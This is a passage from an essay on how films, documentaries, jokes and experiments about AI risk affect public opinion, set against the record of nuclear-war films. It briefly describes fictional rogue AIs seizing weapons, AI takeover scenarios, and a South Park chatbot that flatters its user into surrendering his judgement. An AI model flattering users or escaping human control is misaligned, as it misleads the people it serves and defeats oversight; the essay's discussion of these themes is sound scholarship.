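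This counts against the idea that frightening fiction generally breeds despair. But the heroine of *The Hunger Games* fights an identifiable enemy and has some success, while the people of Lawrence, Kansas, in *The Day After* can only sicken. Viewers seem to pick up a remedy when a story contains one, and in stories like *The Hunger Games* the remedy is revolt rather than conventional politics. Soon after the story ended, Jones and Paris asked people what they would justify, so their results do not show that anybody became more likely to take part in violence. A campaign that wants its audience to vote or lobby would still have to be careful about which kind of action its heroes take.

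## Films, fiction and jokes about AI, and their measured effects

Films about nuclear war had one danger to explain, but the films and jokes about artificial intelligence that came out in 2025 and 2026 deal with several. These include machines that turn on people, reckless companies, disappearing jobs, and people who let software make more and more of their decisions. Researchers who warn about AI often mean existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and only some of the films are about that.

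Whether the villain is a company or an escaped machine may affect what viewers do afterwards. They can ask a government to regulate a company, but there is little they can ask anyone to do about a machine that has already escaped.

### Machines, companies and jobs

In *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), the rogue AI from the previous film, which President Biden had watched, takes over one country's nuclear weapons after another, and Tom Cruise's character has a few days to stop it. The film took nearly $600 million worldwide, far more than anything else described here. In Gore Verbinski's comedy *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die*, which opened in American cinemas in February 2026, a man from the future recruits the customers of a Los Angeles diner to fight a rogue AI. Both films leave it to a few heroes to stop the AI, so viewers learn very little about what they could do themselves.

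In Park Chan-wook's black comedy *No Other Choice* (2025), a paper company lays off a manager, who then murders the other candidates for the job he wants. He gets the job and ends up almost alone in an automated factory.

Other film-makers blame the people who build AI. Luca Guadagnino's comic drama *Artificial* follows Ilya Sutskever, a researcher who leaves Google to help start OpenAI. Its head, Sam Altman, pushes the company to grow at the expense of its ideals until Sutskever has to stand up to him. The A.V. Club's *Artificial doesn’t pull punches in its scathingly comic look at OpenAI’s origins* (2026) calls Altman a "Bond villain" and notes that the science is secondary to the human drama. A viewer could come away with a low opinion of Altman but no clearer idea of why an AI system might be dangerous. Satirical news was also more persuasive when it targeted people or groups, so the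 film may change views of Altman more than views of AI risk.

Amazon planned to distribute *Artificial* but dropped it in the summer of 2026. The A.V. Club notes Amazon's strategic partnership with OpenAI and speculates that the film upset people there. Netflix, Focus and others also turned the film down before the independent distributor Neon stepped in (Loving, 2026, *Neon in Talks to Rescue Luca Guadagnino's Sam Altman Biopic 'Artificial'*). Neon will release it in the United States on Christmas Day, and it opens in Britain and Ireland on 22 January 2027 (Hibbs, 2026, *OpenAI CEO biopic Artificial from Luca Guadagnino confirms release date*).

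So far mainly critics and festival audiences have seen *Artificial*. Sky TG24's *Artificial di Luca Guadagnino conquista la critica al debutto a NY* (2026) reports that the first reactions at the New York Film Festival in October described a black comedy with a strong impact. Zacharek (2026) also liked the film in her *Time* review, *'Artificial' Is a Hugely Entertaining Movie About Despair for the Future*. The headline's pairing of entertainment and despair recalls Susan Sontag's objection to *Dr. Strangelove*, which she disliked for being so cheerful about the end of the world.

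Jesse Armstrong, who created the television series *Succession*, wrote and directed *Mountainhead* for HBO in 2025. Four very rich technology executives spend a weekend in the mountains while an AI feature on a platform one of them owns spreads convincing fake videos around the world, and violence breaks out in country after country. They treat the crisis as a business opportunity. Berman's (2025) review, *'Mountainhead' Proves Tech Titans Are Beyond Satire*, raises the problem that exaggeration adds little if real executives already behave like Armstrong's characters. Kubrick had less trouble with this, because most of his audience had never heard a nuclear strategist talk. Some of Armstrong's viewers also needed help with the language. *From 'chunky numbers' to 'Decel'* (MacLellan, 2025) explains the film's slang, including "decel", an insult for someone who wants to slow technology down.

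Nick Holt's documentary *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, which premiered at the Tribeca Festival in New York on 6 June 2026, is serious despite its joking title. Holt interviews scientists, programmers and entrepreneurs who have changed their minds about AI, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who tells him "my main mission now is to warn people". Weitzman (2026), reviewing the film for TheWrap, found AI's makers scarier than AI itself. Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine*, another 2026 documentary, covers earlier history and concentrates on the enthusiasm for eugenics among Silicon Valley's founders.

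### *The AI Doc*

The documentary closest to the warnings about existential risk is *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, whose subtitle echoes that of *Dr. Strangelove*. Roher is about to become a father and wants to know what kind of world his child will live in. He interviews the heads of the leading AI companies, researchers who expect catastrophe, and critics who think the talk of catastrophe is hype. *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* quotes one interviewee, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, as saying he has friends working on AI risk who think "their kids won't see high school". The reviewer admits that it is comforting to brush off such talk.

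According to Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future*, Roher made the film for people who occasionally use a chatbot but do not know why chatbots are controversial. He ends up an "apocaloptimist", someone who takes AI's dangers seriously but remains hopeful.

Emily Bender, a linguist who appears in the film, thinks it misinforms those viewers. *A tale of two "AI" documentaries* (Muldowney and Bender, 2026) describes how Roher first talks to the "doomers" and becomes convinced that misery or extinction is coming. When his wife asks him to find some hope, he talks to the "boosters", who promise wonders. Muldowney and Bender consider both groups' claims the same kind of hype, since both assume that the technology is enormously powerful, and they recommend *Ghost in the Machine* instead. Like the two Kansas families who argued over *The Day After*, Bender judged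 the film by a position she already held. But her complaint is about accuracy, and it would stand even if the film proved very persuasive.

The Center for Humane Technology's page for Roher's film, *The AI Doc*, offers viewers a discussion guide, a "roadmap" of laws and design standards, and a movement to join. This gives them more to do than ABC's discussion guide for *The Day After* did, but it only helps people who look for the page.

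Few people saw *The AI Doc* at the cinema. The Numbers' *The AI Doc* (2026) records an opening weekend of $646,020 in 786 cinemas and a total of about $1.27 million. At roughly $12 a ticket, that is about 106,000 people, with fewer than 70 per cinema over the opening weekend. *The Day After* had more than 700 times as many viewers in one evening. Streaming has since added to the audience for *The AI Doc*, but ticket sales don't show by how much.

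| Work | Main danger | Reach | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) | A rogue machine | Nearly $600 million worldwide | Cinema run over |
| *Mountainhead* (2025) | Reckless executives | 1.3 million viewers in its first five days | On HBO's streaming service |
| *The AI Doc* (2026) | Extinction, among others | $1.27 million in American cinemas | Streaming on Peacock |
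| *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About* (2026) | The makers of AI | Festival audience | Had its premiere in June |
| *Artificial* (2026) | A company that puts speed before safety | Festival audiences | Opens on 25 December |

The *Mountainhead* figure comes from The Daily Beast's *‘Succession’ Creator’s Newest Project Becomes Most-Watched HBO Original Film*, which reports that no HBO original film had done as well since 2020. The comedy reached perhaps twelve times as many people in five days as the documentary did in its whole cinema run. Most of that difference may be unrelated to humor, because cable subscribers could watch the comedy at home without buying a ticket.

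### What is known about the audiences

No survey of people who watched *The AI Doc* appears to have been published, and the available reactions come from a handful of people with a professional interest. A computer scientist at Dartmouth College who had already seen the film arranged a screening there and led a panel of professors, according to the college's *AI’s Future Depends on Today’s Choices* (2026). One contributor to a collection of responses from New York University's School of Professional Studies wanted Roher to question the people running AI companies much harder. Neither group resembles the occasional chatbot users Roher was trying to reach.

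*Artificial* offers a better opportunity, because most of the public cannot see it until Christmas Day. Researchers could copy the best surveys around *The Day After* by questioning people both now and in January. They would be starting late, as several of those teams did, because the press has covered the film's troubles since June.

### Experiments with warnings

Until someone does that, the evidence comes from experiments in which people read or hear a serious warning about AI. The largest, by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, tested critics' common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. One interviewee in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* observed that famous thought experiments make superintelligence very easy to talk about, which does not mean that it poses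 the greatest risk.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Three groups each saw five headlines with short introductions. One group's were about catastrophe, another's about present harms and the third's about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ only in subject.

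People who read about catastrophe rated AI as more capable of causing one than the control group did. On a scale from 1 to 5, the difference was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, about the same as one person in four moving up one step. On a scale from 1 to 10, the effect was weaker and was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

Reading catastrophe headlines did not consistently reduce people's concern about present harms. In the second experiment, readers of these headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of 10, as the critics would predict, but the difference narrowly missed significance after correction. In the third, with 4,800 people, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts this as evidence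 against distraction in individuals, but points out that regulators and funders could still be distracted. Reading five headlines once is also much less exposure than years of coverage.

Participants thought catastrophic outcomes less likely than present harms but, oddly, rated the impact of the two, if they happened, about the same. Taken literally, this means human extinction would have about as much impact as biased software. Many people probably use the top of a scale for anything serious. Participants may also have pictured extinction only vaguely, as Fiske found with nuclear war.

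A harsher warning had a clearer effect. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans packets of articles and asked about AI before and after. They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as writing that a model "thinks", affects readers' views. It made little or no difference. For comparison, another group read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risk. In one passage the writers warned that AI's capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons".

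The 97 people who read the Doomsday packet and passed a comprehension test came away with a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing.

| Outcome in the Doomsday group | Bayes factor | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society | 147,324 for a change | Views became less positive |
| Whether safety testing works | 37 for a change | Confidence fell |
| Whether AI will replace human workers | 7 for no change | Views stayed much the same |
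| Whether the developer is responsible for harm | 3 for no change | Views stayed much the same |
| Whether humans will lose control of AI | Inconclusive | Could be either |

The results on society had a Bayes factor of about 147,000, meaning they were about 147,000 times more probable if reading the packet changed views than if it did not. This is strong evidence that views changed, but the change may have been modest, because a small shift can produce a huge Bayes factor if nearly everyone shifts in the same direction.

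The result on safety testing is weaker than it looks. The researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, always in the same order, so the second set may have produced more pessimistic answers regardless of what people had read. Readers of the neutral packets answered the same questions and could have served as a control group, but the main analysis compares Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers. The result on society is more reliable because that question was identical both times.

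Safety testing is one of the main remedies proposed for AI. If the fall in confidence is real, readers who lost faith in testing might demand stricter laws out of concern or give up in despair, and Hou and colleagues did not ask which. Curiously, a packet about catastrophe did not clearly shift opinions on losing control of AI, the central fear in most such warnings. Here too the questions differed before and after, which would make a change harder to see.

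### A talk about extinction

The third study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), reports surveys of the audience before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned of extinction from AI for many years, spoke for thirteen minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then answered objections from Greg Kestin, a physics teacher at the university, and questions from the audience. The two men ran the surveys and published the results themselves.

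Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys, which asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or something equally severe and permanent. The average answer rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from the band around 50% to the band around 70%, but this overstates the change, because people chose between seven wide bands and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times.

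| How much people already knew | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their answers most, and the only two experts who changed theirs became less worried. The audience was far from typical, because people who go out on a weekday evening to hear a talk with that title are already interested, and some may have felt that a higher number was the polite answer. There was no comparison group, and nobody asked the audience again a month later, when the effect might well have faded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%.

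People had to assume that AI companies would carry on "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so an answer of 70% need not reflect despair, because the person may still believe that intervention would work. After the event, 96% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 85% agreed strongly. That looks more like concern than fatalism, but people can call something a priority without expecting anyone to succeed at it, and the survey had no question about whether the danger could be reduced.

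### Stories compared with arguments

The three studies so far used headlines, articles and a talk. Films tell stories, and most experiments with stories have been about other subjects or milder kinds of AI.

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps people write a short story about their own life after a policy has failed. The participant answers questions about work and family. A language model then drafts an opening and suggests the next few words whenever the participant pauses. In one experiment, people wrote about waiting fourteen months for a specialist because the government had cut funding for training doctors, and in another, about a cyberattack on satellites. Other participants read an expert's story on the same issue or used the system to write about an unrelated topic, such as meeting a celebrity.

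In both experiments, writing about their own lives made people feel closer to the risk. About 64% of the writers felt closer to it than the average reader of the expert's story did. The effect on policy opinions was less consistent. On satellites, about 71% of the writers were more supportive of protection than the average reader. On science funding the figure was only 56%, and the writers did not differ reliably from people who had written about celebrities.

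The researchers had expected larger effects on satellites, a subject that divides people less. They had also changed their questions between the two experiments, which could account for part of the gap. In the science experiment, the effect on opinions came almost entirely from people who knew little about the subject. This fits the Harvard results, where newcomers' opinions changed most, and it suggests that AI films will affect people who have not yet thought about AI more than those who follow the arguments. But neither experiment was about AI risk, and co-writing a story for six minutes is very different from watching *The AI Doc*.

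Stories can also widen the range of harms people think of. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) sorted the harms that participants named into 17 types. Among people who read no story, 79% of answers fell into three types: worse health, loss of a service and loss of privacy. The study measured the variety of answers by entropy, which was 2.33 without a story, 2.93 after reading one and 3.70 after reading and discussing one. This is equivalent to spreading answers evenly over about 5, 8 and 13 types. Most of the gain came with the discussion, which gives some support to the viewing parties that freeze activists organised in 1983 and to the discussion guide for Roher's film.

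Stories can also reduce fear. In *How multimodal narrative and visual representations of human-like service robots shape attitudes*, people who saw videos and read short stories about friendly, humanlike robots became 0.41 standard deviations less negative about robots. This effect is larger than most effects of frightening messages. An estimate of how fiction affects opinions of AI would have to include stories about friendly robots as well as frightening ones.

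### Killer robots

Political scientists had earlier asked whether science fiction affects policy on autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which began in 2013, wants a treaty against weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. Its name sounds like a film title, and its opponents accused it of scaring the public. Charli Carpenter found that Americans supported a ban campaign just as much when the question referred to "fully autonomous weapons" instead of "killer robots". People feared the weapons under either name. She thought the name did affect how the media covered the campaign. As with *The Day After*, a vivid image could draw attention to an issue even where opinion hardly changed.

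Kevin Young and Carpenter followed this up in 2018 with a survey experiment on whether science fiction influences political fact. Their answer, given in the paper's title, was "Yes and No". They chose autonomous weapons as their subject because, as they explain on the political science website Good Authority, campaigners and journalists were already using images from popular culture to discuss them. They found that people who had watched more films about armed AI were more opposed to the weapons. The films may have increased their opposition, or people who worry about armed machines may like watching films about them.

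Some AI researchers have the opposite worry, that science fiction makes people dismiss the danger. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists this as one way public discussion of existential risk could go wrong. If careful planning reminds people of an entertaining film, they may take it less seriously than they should. The worry is reasonable, and a film like *The Final Reckoning* gives politicians an easy way to mock a warning. None of the experiments described above measured this effect. To measure it, researchers could show some people a clip from a robot film, then give everyone the same sober warning and ask how seriously they took it.

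### Jokes about AI

Comedians and internet users constantly make fun of AI, and many of the jokes are about gradually losing control to it, which is hard to dramatise because there is no single decisive moment. In "Sickofancy", a 2025 episode of *South Park*, a character asks ChatGPT for advice about his failing business. It praises all his ideas, however stupid, and he willingly lets its advice replace his own judgement because it is pleasant to talk to.

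Among people who work on AI, the best-known image is the shoggoth, a monster with many eyes and tentacles borrowed from the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft. In the meme it wears a small smiley-face mask. The monster stands for what a language model learns from enormous amounts of text, and the mask for the later training that makes it polite. The point is that a chatbot's good manners are weak evidence about the underlying model, but somebody who doesn't know the argument just sees a funny monster. In 2025 people also took up "clanker", an insult for robots from *Star Wars*, to complain about chatbots and delivery robots. That joke mostly expresses irritation and has little to do with catastrophe.

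The AI experiments described here tested headlines, articles, a talk and serious stories, but no jokes. General research on humour suggests that a comic warning about AI would win attention but change few opinions. That research did not cover AI, though, and AI may be different because many people use it every day and find it useful. A joke about a chatbot that flatters its user is about something they have seen, whereas nobody in the audience of *Dr. Strangelove* had used the machine in the film.

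Viewers may also misread satire about AI, but this is untested. Conservatives who watched Stephen Colbert often thought he meant what he said, and a viewer who admires technology executives could similarly enjoy the confidence of the ones in *Mountainhead*. A viewer who already distrusts such executives might find the film persuasive about billionaires but conclude nothing about AI. To separate these reactions, researchers would need to test funny and serious versions of the same warning and ask people what they thought the joke was about.

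### Polls on worry, catastrophe and regulation

YouGov, the Pew Research Center and Gallup have all asked Americans about AI, and students surveyed undergraduates at Harvard. The questions measure different things.

| Survey | What it asked | Result | What the answer measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | Should reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority? | 70% of 1,001 voters agreed | Priority |
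| Harvard undergraduates, 2024 | The same | About 40% of 273 agreed | Priority |
| YouGov, 2025 | Are you concerned that AI could end the human race? | About four in ten were | Fear of catastrophe |
| Pew, 2025 | Are you more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life? | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited | General worry |
| Gallup, 2025 | Should the government keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly? | 80% said yes | Support for regulation |
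| Pew, 2025 | How much control do you have over whether AI is used in your life? | Nearly six in ten said little or none | Something close to efficacy |

All of these polls date from 2025 or earlier, and AI has advanced so much since then that opinion may well have changed. Even then, worry was much more common than excitement, and support for regulation was more common than worry, so many people who were not especially worried still wanted rules. American voters and Harvard undergraduates answered the same question very differently. The undergraduates were young and used to the technology, and a small student survey is a poor guide to anyone else's views.

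Worry and hopelessness are hard to tell apart in these figures. Half the people in each of two countries could be more concerned than excited, but most of the worried in the first might believe that regulation would work, while most in the second might think that nothing would. Campaigners could expect many more recruits in the first country.

Pew's question about control comes closest to separating them, but it is about people's control over their own use of AI. Someone may feel unable to avoid AI at work and still think that Congress could prevent a disaster. Broad support for rules combined with a widespread feeling of powerlessness does resemble American opinion on the nuclear freeze in the early 1980s.

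Pollsters could do better by following Diamond and Bachman's work on high school seniors, which measured worry and despair separately in the same students. A poll on AI would need to ask each person how often they worry about it, how likely they think a catastrophe is, and whether they think governments or citizens could prevent one.

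## How far the nuclear record applies to AI

Some campaigners already want an AI equivalent of ABC's film *The Day After*, without waiting for better polls. In the Center for Humane Technology's March 2026 podcast *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*, the centre's co-founder Aza Raskin said he and Tristan Harris had been saying for a couple of years that "we need a Day After for AI". Harris said the film was no magic bullet, but credited it with crystallising a mass movement against nuclear weapons and helping Reagan understand the human stakes of his decisions.

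### The case for an AI version of The Day After

The fullest written version of the argument is *Someone should fund an AGI Blockbuster*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed the dangers of AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) The post argues that the public knows about extinction from AI only through films like *The Terminator* and dismisses it as silly. Expert warnings have not slowed the companies down, and nobody observed the six-month pause that many researchers asked for in 2023. The post concludes that a well-made blockbuster may be the only way to change public opinion, and that politicians may need that change before they pass serious laws.

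The film would open in mid-2025 with clumsy AI agents and flawed chatbots. Progress would build slowly enough for the audience to feel how growth compounds, and the world would end only in the last few minutes. The companies would resemble real ones, and the script would include remedies such as compulsory safety tests before release.

History supports this plan less than its advocates think. Both the mass movement and most of Reagan's views on nuclear war predated the film, which hardly changed opinion on weapons policy. Raskin quoted Reagan's diary entry that the country must do all it can to prevent a nuclear war, but left out "to have a deterrent", which comes just before the mention of preventing war. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Harris said the film aired on a Tuesday and thought Reagan had watched it in the White House. ABC showed it on a Sunday, and Reagan saw it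 at Camp David.

The LessWrong writer cites three other films, and credits the first, the climate disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), with making people see more risk. As with *Don't Look Up*, its viewers chose to watch it, so they may already have differed from other people. The writer says *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's climate documentary, made people more willing to cut emissions, but concedes that such changes fade unless the subject stays in the news. *Slaughterbots* (2017), a short film about swarms of killer drones, reached diplomats at the United Nations, but they had been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014.

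The claim that the public dismisses the danger is only partly right. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% were more supportive of federal regulation. Some probably gave the answer they thought he wanted, but people who regarded the whole subject as a joke would hardly have been persuaded so easily.

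AI's main weakness as a public issue is low salience. In June 2025, Trippenbach's organisation, the Seismic Foundation, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. *The Day After* was most effective at raising salience, though only for a few weeks. An AI film could do the same, and it would be most useful shortly before a vote. The freeze campaign had no upcoming vote when *The Day After* aired in November 1983.

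Film-makers would also struggle to keep up with the technology. A blockbuster that opened with the chatbots of mid-2025 would already look dated. The producers of *The AI Doc* hoped to finish in about nine months, but took two and a half years. Ted Tremper, one of the producers, said they had to concentrate on things that would stay true, such as how companies build the systems. ABC did not have this problem, because a warhead does much the same damage from one year to the next.

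### Talking about jobs and children instead

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to talk about harm to jobs, children and relationships, and to stop leading with extinction. They argue that people avoid reminders of their own death and, when they can't, cling harder to what they already believe. People also underestimate compounding growth. Something that doubles every six months grows 32-fold in two and a half years. People engage most easily with dangers that connect with their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

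In October 2025 the team tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The team wanted to find messages that would get people to sign a petition or contact a representative. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. Jobs scored highest and children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

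This method is good at ranking messages but cannot show how well any of them works. In the simplest scoring, a message's score is the number of times people picked it as best, minus the number of times they picked it as worst, divided by the number of times they saw it. Every question produces one best and one worst, so the scores average about zero and some message has to come last, however persuasive it is. Suppose a message about jobs would get 12 people in a hundred to sign a petition and one about extinction would get 9. The extinction message could lose nearly every comparison and still bring in three-quarters as many signatures.

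The focus groups also showed a weakness in the winning theme. Although people cared a great deal about jobs, they rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Google searches give the strategy better support. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence warning signed by leading researchers, but were very low even then. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had talked at length with a chatbot.

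*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a study Tabi Ward led as an honours thesis, suggests why one death drew so much attention. Ward's team gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short story about a risk such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Half of the stories followed one victim and half described the problem with statistics. Both kinds made people more concerned, but the stories with a single victim had a larger effect. This is also a reason to make films, since extinction from AI has no victims yet but a screenwriter can invent some, as ABC did with its surgeon and farming family.

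Trippenbach and colleagues hope that laws prompted by everyday harms will also guard against catastrophe. Safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability would apply both to a chatbot that endangers teenagers and to a system that might escape control. But the researchers admit that campaigns could stop at parental controls and age limits, which would calm the public without giving regulators real power.

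Strontium-90 in milk was an everyday harm, and it helped make nuclear testing a public issue in a way that deterrence theory never had. After the 1963 test ban treaty addressed the contamination, public concern collapsed, even though testing sped up. The treaty did show that the American and Soviet governments could reach an agreement, and others followed. But a campaign about an everyday harm from AI may likewise lose its supporters once that harm is fixed.

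Campaigners may not have to choose between warning about catastrophe and addressing present harms. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about catastrophe did not reliably reduce people's concern about present harms. A film about extinction can also start a conversation about AI in everyday life. After Dartmouth showed *The AI Doc*, the panel moved from superintelligence to how society uses AI and who benefits.

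### Does the fear come from fiction?

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, wants Washington to stop letting "science fiction" influence AI policy. In Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), he called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense". Fewer restrictions would let him sell more chips. But he also told an interviewer quoted by Futurism that those he calls doomers also say "a lot of very sensible things".

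Teresa Heffernan, a critic of the AI industry, makes the scholarly version of the objection in *Orga is not Mecha*. She argues that people in AI came to believe in dangerous superintelligent machines by reading fiction literally. She also calls the fear a psychological displacement, in which people worry about autonomous machines because they cannot face their responsibility for the damage that a resource-intensive industry does to society and the environment.

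Heffernan may be right about where some of the fear began, but that would not show that the danger is unreal. Nuclear bombs were real even though H. G. Wells had described "atomic bombs" in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free* and, as Weart showed, nuclear fear drew on much older stories about alchemists and magicians. The post *Current AI harms are also sci-fi* makes the same point about AI, noting that much of what once existed only in science fiction now exists. A commenter objected that faster-than-light travel and teleportation are no closer than they were. Resemblance to a film is therefore a poor reason either to fear AI or to dismiss the fear.

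People who argue about AI in public have reasons for their views besides the films they have seen, and those reasons are what matter. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview show. It found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides disagreed about what will happen and what causes what, but rarely about the present state of AI. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, agree that extinction would be unacceptable, but differ on how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. The study covers only what guests said, so a film could still have started some of them worrying.

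Fiction can also make people fear the wrong version of a real danger. A comment under *Seeking tangible examples of AI catastrophes* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom on "good-story bias", the tendency to overestimate the probability of scenarios that would make a good film because they seem familiar. The commenter thinks most of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe would not make a clear story. A writer in *Followup on Terminator* worries that if researchers compare their concerns to a film, people will assume they got them from the film. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Drezner's *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, has already jokingly described part of the AI safety community as "people who saw Terminator too many times".

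### Where the two dangers differ

Viewers in 1983 knew that nuclear weapons worked. Trippenbach and colleagues use this to explain why *The Day After*, which they count as a success, could hold an audience with mass death when AI campaigners cannot. Hiroshima and Nagasaki were in the schoolbooks, and millions of people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. The point about memory fits Europe and Japan better than the United States, where no mainland city had been bombed. But American viewers still knew that the weapons were real, whereas an AI takeover is a forecast, which makes an AI film easier to dismiss as only a movie.

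An AI film might change more minds than nuclear films did, however. Nearly all Americans already believed that a nuclear war would be terrible, while opinions about AI are less settled, and at the Harvard talk the people who knew least changed their answers most. But films are best at showing the harm something would do, and LeCun and Yampolskiy already agree about how bad an AI catastrophe would be. *The Day After* seems to have done little to change how likely Americans thought a nuclear war was. An AI film that showed only the catastrophe would not explain how it could happen, which is the part of the argument people most need to hear.

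People could support a nuclear freeze without giving up anything useful, whereas someone who relies on a chatbot at work may not want politicians to slow its makers down. But people who use AI often can still worry about it. Trippenbach and colleagues identified a group they call "Tech-Positive Urbanites", about 20 million people across the five countries, who use AI avidly and are more willing than most to let it manage their money or mentor their children. They are also twice as likely as the average person to say that AI could soon do almost everything in their job, and they protest more often. Film-makers could find an audience among them, though their main worry is work.

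*The Day After* was a shared event on television because most American viewers had only three commercial networks to choose from. Raskin hopes for a film that makes "all mammals feel the same thing at the same time", but *The AI Doc* had a tiny cinema audience compared with *The Day After*. A scattered audience also means less of the talk and news coverage that affected even people who had not watched ABC's film. With streaming, however, a campaign can organise screenings whenever it needs them, without waiting for a network. Such screenings may be worthwhile, because *The AI Doc*'s test audiences were glad to have seen it with other people.

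AI campaigners' demands are harder to explain in a petition than the nuclear freeze, which a voter could understand in a few seconds. Campaigners have asked for safety tests, audits, limits on computing power, liability laws and a pause. Daniel Kwan, another producer of *The AI Doc*, said that nuclear war has one obvious worst case, while AI touches so much of life that "you could make a million movies". He hoped viewers would leave certain only that AI's current path is "not the one we want".

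A viewer could agree with Kwan and still not know what to do next. Jonathan Wang, a third producer, recalled a journalist who had watched alone and kept repeating, "It's over, man." The campaign around the film invites viewers to join a movement, but the Center for Humane Technology's *"The AI Doc" Opens Friday* describes its aim as a "more humane" future for AI, which is much vaguer than a freeze.

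Campaigners could still make a short demand about AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Such a ban might be harder to enforce than a nuclear freeze, because satellite images could show how many missile silos a country had but cannot show what a data centre is computing.

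On a smaller scale, Kwan and his colleagues also helped start the Creators Coalition on AI, which brought film-industry union leaders together to work out what AI would do to their members. Raskin thinks that teachers and lawyers could do the same. People who feel powerless over the whole technology may still believe that their union can win something, and the anti-nuclear campaigns struggled to give people that sense of efficacy. But a union contract about scripts and actors' likenesses would do little to prevent an AI takeover.

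AI companies also warn the public about their own products. Tremper contrasted them with the makers of asbestos and leaded petrol, who hid the harm. The heads of the AI companies have said publicly that the technology could be catastrophic, even while they promote it. A film-maker can therefore have an insider give the warning, which ought to make it more believable. But sceptics can easily dismiss such warnings as self-serving. In September 2026, Huang said in Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) that AI fears were designed to generate cybersecurity business. Many people may be receptive to that claim, since the Seismic Foundation's survey found that 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did.

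Some of the scientists who built the atomic bomb campaigned about its dangers after 1945. Most had left the weapons programme by then and had nothing to sell. A company that warns of extinction while raising money to build the next system is in a weaker position, because listeners can't easily tell whether the warning is honest alarm, a sales pitch or both.

Harm from AI may not arrive all at once. In *Today's AI Threat*, a February 2024 essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack criticise people who equate AI with a sudden nuclear attack. They say the comparison risks repeating the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the arms race's most dangerous dynamics. They prefer to compare AI with nuclear winter, in which damage spreads through global systems in uncertain ways, and point to disinformation and polarisation as disruption that has already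 begun.

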